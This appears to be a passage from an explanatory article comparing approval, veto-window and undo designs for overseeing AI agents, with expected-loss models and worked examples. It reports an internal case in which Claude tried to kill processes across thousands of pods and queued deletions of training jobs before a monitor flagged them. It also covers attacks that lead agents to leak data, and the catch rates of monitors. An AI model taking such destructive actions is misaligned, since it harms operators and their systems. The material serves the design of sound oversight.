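Missing an early chance to act could make her more or less likely to take a later one. Experiments by Zeelenberg and colleagues suggest that doing nothing again after a loss may be harder to excuse. But in 1995 Orit Tykocinski and colleagues described an opposite tendency, which they called "inaction inertia". People were less willing to take a discount if they had missed a much larger one than if they had missed one that was only slightly larger.

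This suggests that people are more likely to use undo when it works nearly as well as stopping the action would have. If the manager misses the countdown but can still restore a deleted file from the bin, she has lost almost nothing and will probably restore it. If she can only ask 200 customers to delete a spreadsheet, that may seem so much worse than pressing "Stop" that she puts it off, even though asking early could still keep some of them from opening it.

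## Which design suits which action?

Undo suits actions whose harm someone will notice and can fully reverse, such as most edits to a local file. Active approval suits actions that are irreversible but not urgent, such as sending the price list. A veto window makes the most sense when waiting for an answer would do damage, as with a failing server. A simple model of expected loss supports these choices, but they can change with how often the person is at her screen and how well she spots mistakes.

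### Expected loss under each design

Let *h* be the chance that an action is harmful and *L* the loss if it is. The person is paying attention with probability *a*, and if so, catches a harmful action with probability *d*. With undo, *u* is the chance that somebody notices the harm and fully reverses it, which requires all four conditions for reversal to hold.

- Under active approval, a harmful action runs only if she is there and misses the problem, so the expected loss is *hLa*(1 − *d*).
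- Under a veto window, it runs unless she is there and catches the problem, so the expected loss is *hL*(1 − *ad*).
- With undo, it always runs, and the loss stands unless somebody reverses it, so the expected loss is *hL*(1 − *u*).

Subtracting the first from the second gives:

$$hL(1-ad) - hLa(1-d) = hL(1-a)$$

If *a* and *d* are the same under both designs, approval and a veto window differ only when nobody is watching. A more careful reviewer lowers the loss by the same amount under both.

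Suppose 1% of actions are harmful, each harmful action does 1,000 units of damage, and the person is there 80% of the time. Let *d* be 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. That figure comes from a coding study, so the results illustrate the model but don't predict how often a manager would spot a wrong attachment.

| Design | Calculation | Expected loss per action |
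|---|---|---|
| Active approval | 10 × 0.8 × 0.864 | 6.9 |
| Veto window | 10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.136) | 8.9 |
| Undo, if it works 90% of the time | 10 × 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Undo, if it works 5% of the time | 10 × 0.95 | 9.5 |

With reviewers this poor, undo beats approval if it works more than 31% of the time. If people caught 76% of harmful actions, as they did with the most informative approval request, undo would have to work more than 81% of the time to beat approval.

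A fraud-detection system in Michigan shows what can happen when *a* is low. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the state's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. The software sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check. If nobody answered, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer was involved. MIDAS treated silence as permission to proceed, as a veto window does, although unlike with an office agent, the people who had to object were the ones accused.

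### When the manager gets back from lunch

The approval formula assumes that an action never runs if the person is away, but the request is often still pending when she returns. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, and found that four wait indefinitely for an answer.

If the manager eventually answers every request as carefully as usual, the expected loss under approval is *hL*(1 − *d*), or 8.6 in the example. Approval's advantage over a veto window then shrinks from 2.0 to *hLd*(1 − *a*), which is less than 0.3. If she caught 76% of harmful actions, it would be 1.5. Most of the original advantage came from actions that never ran, including harmless ones.

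### Costs that the formulas leave out

Waiting also holds up harmless actions. Let *c* be the cost of delaying one until the person returns. The delay is worth it if:

$$c < \frac{hLd}{1-h}$$

The share of time she is away cancels out, because it multiplies both the harm prevented and the delay. In the example, the limit is about 1.4 units per harmless action, or 7.7 if she catches 76% of harmful ones. An agent can lower *c* by doing something else while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that is stuck and can either look for the answer itself or ask a person. If asking is only a small burden, the best policy is to ask at once and keep searching while waiting.

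Requests also take up the person's time. The idea of weighing that time against the benefits of automation is much older than language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* used a meeting scheduler to show how software can combine automated help with direct control by the user. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a score for each decision that starts from the benefit to the user and subtracts points for interruptions, questions, lost privacy, and mistakes that need reversing.

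When the risk is small, these costs can outweigh the protection. Suppose a harmful file edit costs $50 to fix, and 1% of edits are harmful. Approval by someone like Anthropic's testers saves about 15 cents per edit compared with no review, but twenty seconds of a manager's time costs 22 cents at $40 an hour.

Finally, *d* can change. If approval fatigue lowers it, each request to approve a trivial edit makes the manager slightly worse at judging the next email.

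### Editing a file, sending the price list and paying an invoice

The next table applies the model to three kinds of action, with *h*, *a* and *d* as before. The losses and the chances of reversal are invented, but the pattern holds for a wide range of values.

| Action | Loss if harmful | Chance of full reversal | Approval | Veto window | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a local file | $50 | 90% | $0.35 | $0.45 | $0.05 |
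| Send the price list | $50,000 | 5% | $346 | $446 | $475 |
| Pay a known supplier | $4,000 | 80% | $28 | $36 | $8 |
| Pay a new account | $4,000 | 10% | $28 | $36 | $36 |

**The file.** Undo is clearly best here, provided it doesn't destroy anyone else's work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested three ways of reversing an agent's edit after someone else had changed the same text file. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight tests. The second method, a merge, compared the original, the agent's version and the current file. It removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged for a person to sort out when they were on the same line. The third method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit.

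The estimate of $50 is also right only if somebody finds the mistake before the agent builds on it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent's later steps can rest on an early assumption that nobody checked. If the file holds the prices for tomorrow's quotes, *L* is much larger than the cost of retyping a line.

For the price list, approval is the best design, but it still leaves most of the risk. Switching from a veto window to approval saves $100 per mailing, and improving the approval request enough to raise *d* from 13.6% to 76% would save another $250. The manager should also be able to swap the attachment from the approval box, so that she can still send the mailing on time. Wang and colleagues note that some software lets people edit an action as well as approve or reject it.

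For **the invoice**, the right design depends on how likely the recipient is to return the money. The agent can pay a regular supplier and report it afterwards, but a new account needs approval. A new account is also more likely to belong to a fraudster, which raises the expected loss under every design. Waghmare and Sufi's default is to ask each time or set a budget in advance for payments and other actions that somebody can make up for at a known cost. A budget limits *L*, but the firm should also restrict the budget to known accounts.

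### Shutting down a failing server

Suppose the wholesaler's order server seems to be failing. A failing server corrupts orders, which costs $100 a minute until somebody shuts it down. An agent proposes to shut the server down, and the agent is right 90% of the time. Shutting down a healthy server costs $10,000 in lost orders.

The engineer on call is at her screen half the time. When she is there, she answers in just under two minutes. Otherwise she answers after 30 minutes. She catches 80% of the mistaken shutdowns she reviews and never stops a necessary one.

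| Design | Cost of delay | Cost of mistaken shutdowns | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | $1,440 | $200 | $1,640 |
| Two-minute veto window | $180 | $600 | $780 |
| Shut down at once | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The veto window is best because it gives the engineer a chance to object without leaving the server to corrupt orders while she is away. The agent should act at once if a mistaken shutdown would cost less than $4,500, and wait for her approval if it would cost more than $31,500.

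Waghmare and Sufi treat any change to a service's availability as hard to recover from, so their defaults would have the agent ask every time. That is too cautious for this server, but it would have been sensible in an internal case that Anthropic reports. Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of programs that run together) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

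An agent can also reduce the risk by making smaller changes. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a system that makes repairs in limited steps. It saves a checkpoint for each step and uses a measure of severity to decide whether to keep or reverse the step. For the order server, the first step might be to stop accepting new orders, which is easier to reverse than a full shutdown.

### Approval for some actions, undo for the rest

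A firm can use different designs for different agent actions. The most common mixture is approval for irreversible actions and undo for the rest. This makes sense under the model because undo works well when *u* is high, and keeping those actions out of the approval queue saves the person's attention for the others.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a working system in which developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it. Scrolling a page never is, so the agent does it without asking. Clicking a button might be, so a language model decides whether to ask for approval.

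Sorting actions by reversibility is hard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats an email as recoverable in one place, but its advice on when to interrupt an agent lists emails among the irreversible actions that always need approval. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools with AI assistance, using five classes from "no effect" to "irreversible". When one of them reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft. Most of the others were higher, partly because he made different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

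Some harmful actions don't look like changes. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recordings of agents under attack and examined 29 cases where they could link the attack to a particular action. Requiring approval for every action that changes something would have caught 18 of them. They also tested a rule that tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read data, it requires approval for anything that could send data out, including opening a web page, unless the destination is on an approved list. This rule caught all 29 and added only nine requests across 1,209 harmless recordings, though it depends on treating web pages as a possible leak. It might still miss the price list, because the firm's customers would probably be on the approved list.

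Another mixture depends on where the agent acts. Wang and colleagues found that Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and a restricted version of Claude Code let the agent act freely inside a sandbox (an isolated workspace) and have it ask only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. This avoids judging every action separately. It also fits how people already decide, since 82% of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. The price list would trigger a request for approval because it leaves the firm.

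A third mixture follows from the model. Approval and a veto window differ only when nobody is watching, so an agent could run a countdown while the manager is using her computer and wait for approval when she isn't. Harmless emails would go out sooner while she was there, and no emails would go out while she was at lunch. Google's Jules does the opposite, since its timer approves the plan after the user has left the page. This mixture's weakness is that the manager may be using her computer without having seen the notice.

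### Preventing harm and keeping someone answerable

A firm may want a person to approve an action because she might catch a mistake, or because it wants someone to answer for the result. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list correcting errors and being accountable as separate roles among the nine that a human can have in an automated process. They argue that it can be fair to hold a person responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.

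The two aims can favour different designs. An automatic reviewer that is always available and catches 89% of harmful actions, the rate for auto mode in Anthropic's experiment, would cut the expected loss in the first example from 6.9 to 1.1. But no person would have decided to run the harmful actions it missed. A firm that mainly wants a record of who approved each action would keep human approval and accept about six times the loss.

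The 2017 crash of the USS *John S. McCain* shows that making a person responsible for a system may do little to prevent harm. Crootof, Kaminski and Price recount that the destroyer's captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards. Steering control then passed to the wrong station. The screen showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. Ten sailors died in the collision that followed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

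*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an employee who reviews 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent and approves some wrongful account freezes. It argues that her approval leaves responsibility with the firm under EU and Indian data-protection law. It notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the person or firm an agent works for and the person who reviews its actions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should consider how effective each form of oversight is, because many failures are outside the reviewer's control.

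A firm can choose whichever design prevents the most harm for each action and separately name the people who answer for the agent's permissions and for repairing its mistakes, so one click doesn't have to serve both aims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the duty to reverse an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it runs in. For the price list, that could be the IT department, which could recall the file from any inboxes it controls. The sales director could answer for letting the agent email customers.

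Few systems seem to be built for this, or at least few public documents describe it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly describe how to record an agent's actions, but only two clearly describe how to recover from them, and only one how an affected person could challenge them. The wholesaler's suppliers would need a way to challenge the agent's actions. They never saw an approval box or a countdown, and a complete log on the wholesaler's computers is no use to them unless they know whom to ask for it.
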